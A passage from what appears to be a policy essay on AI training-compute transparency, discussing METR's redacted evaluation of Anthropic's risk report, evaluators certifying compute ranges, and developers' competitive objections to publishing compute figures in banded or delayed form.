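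The agreement did let METR state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, much as they know that a public model lacks a compute figure. METR could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

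Companies also choose whether to invite evaluators, and one that expects an embarrassing result can decline, so the findings at Anthropic are weak evidence about its competitors. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which would make its figures more credible but wouldn't help with companies that refuse evaluation. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. That could inform lawmakers, but it wouldn't improve the public trend estimate unless they published the compute data.

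An evaluator could confirm a model's training compute without disclosing how the company trained it. METR, for example, might certify that the figure was between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Before seeing the data, the evaluator would need an agreement guaranteeing its right to publish such a range. Otherwise the company could allow publication only when the figure was flattering.

### The competitive objection

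Developers object that all of these remedies would help rivals, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. This is partly a safety argument, since a race between better-informed companies could be faster and more dangerous. The worry is also reasonable for compute figures, because rivals can infer from a surprisingly small total that a better method exists.

A compute total contains no details of a model's design, data or training code, which are much more useful to a competitor. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Claude's approximate compute would have a competitive downside, but judged that the issue had become too important to keep the figure secret.

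The objection is also weaker against a rule that covers everyone. A company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back, but under a common rule it learns about them too. Companies can begin such an exchange without a law, as they did with pretraining losses. When Anthropic published its own curve, Kaplan wrote that it was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. A common rule would still disadvantage the most efficient developer most, because it has the most worth keeping secret.

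Developers could also publish ranges instead of exact figures. If they only had to report which half-order-of-magnitude band a model falls in, such as 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure would be within a factor of 1.8 of the band's geometric midpoint. Even Epoch's best confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of 3. Rivals would learn little from a band that wide, but a trend fitted to such figures would be more accurate than any that outsiders can produce now.

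Developers would be further protected if they published each band a year after the model's release. The latest year would always be missing, but the growth rate for earlier years would be sound. A regulator that needs to act on current models could still require the exact figure immediately and in confidence.
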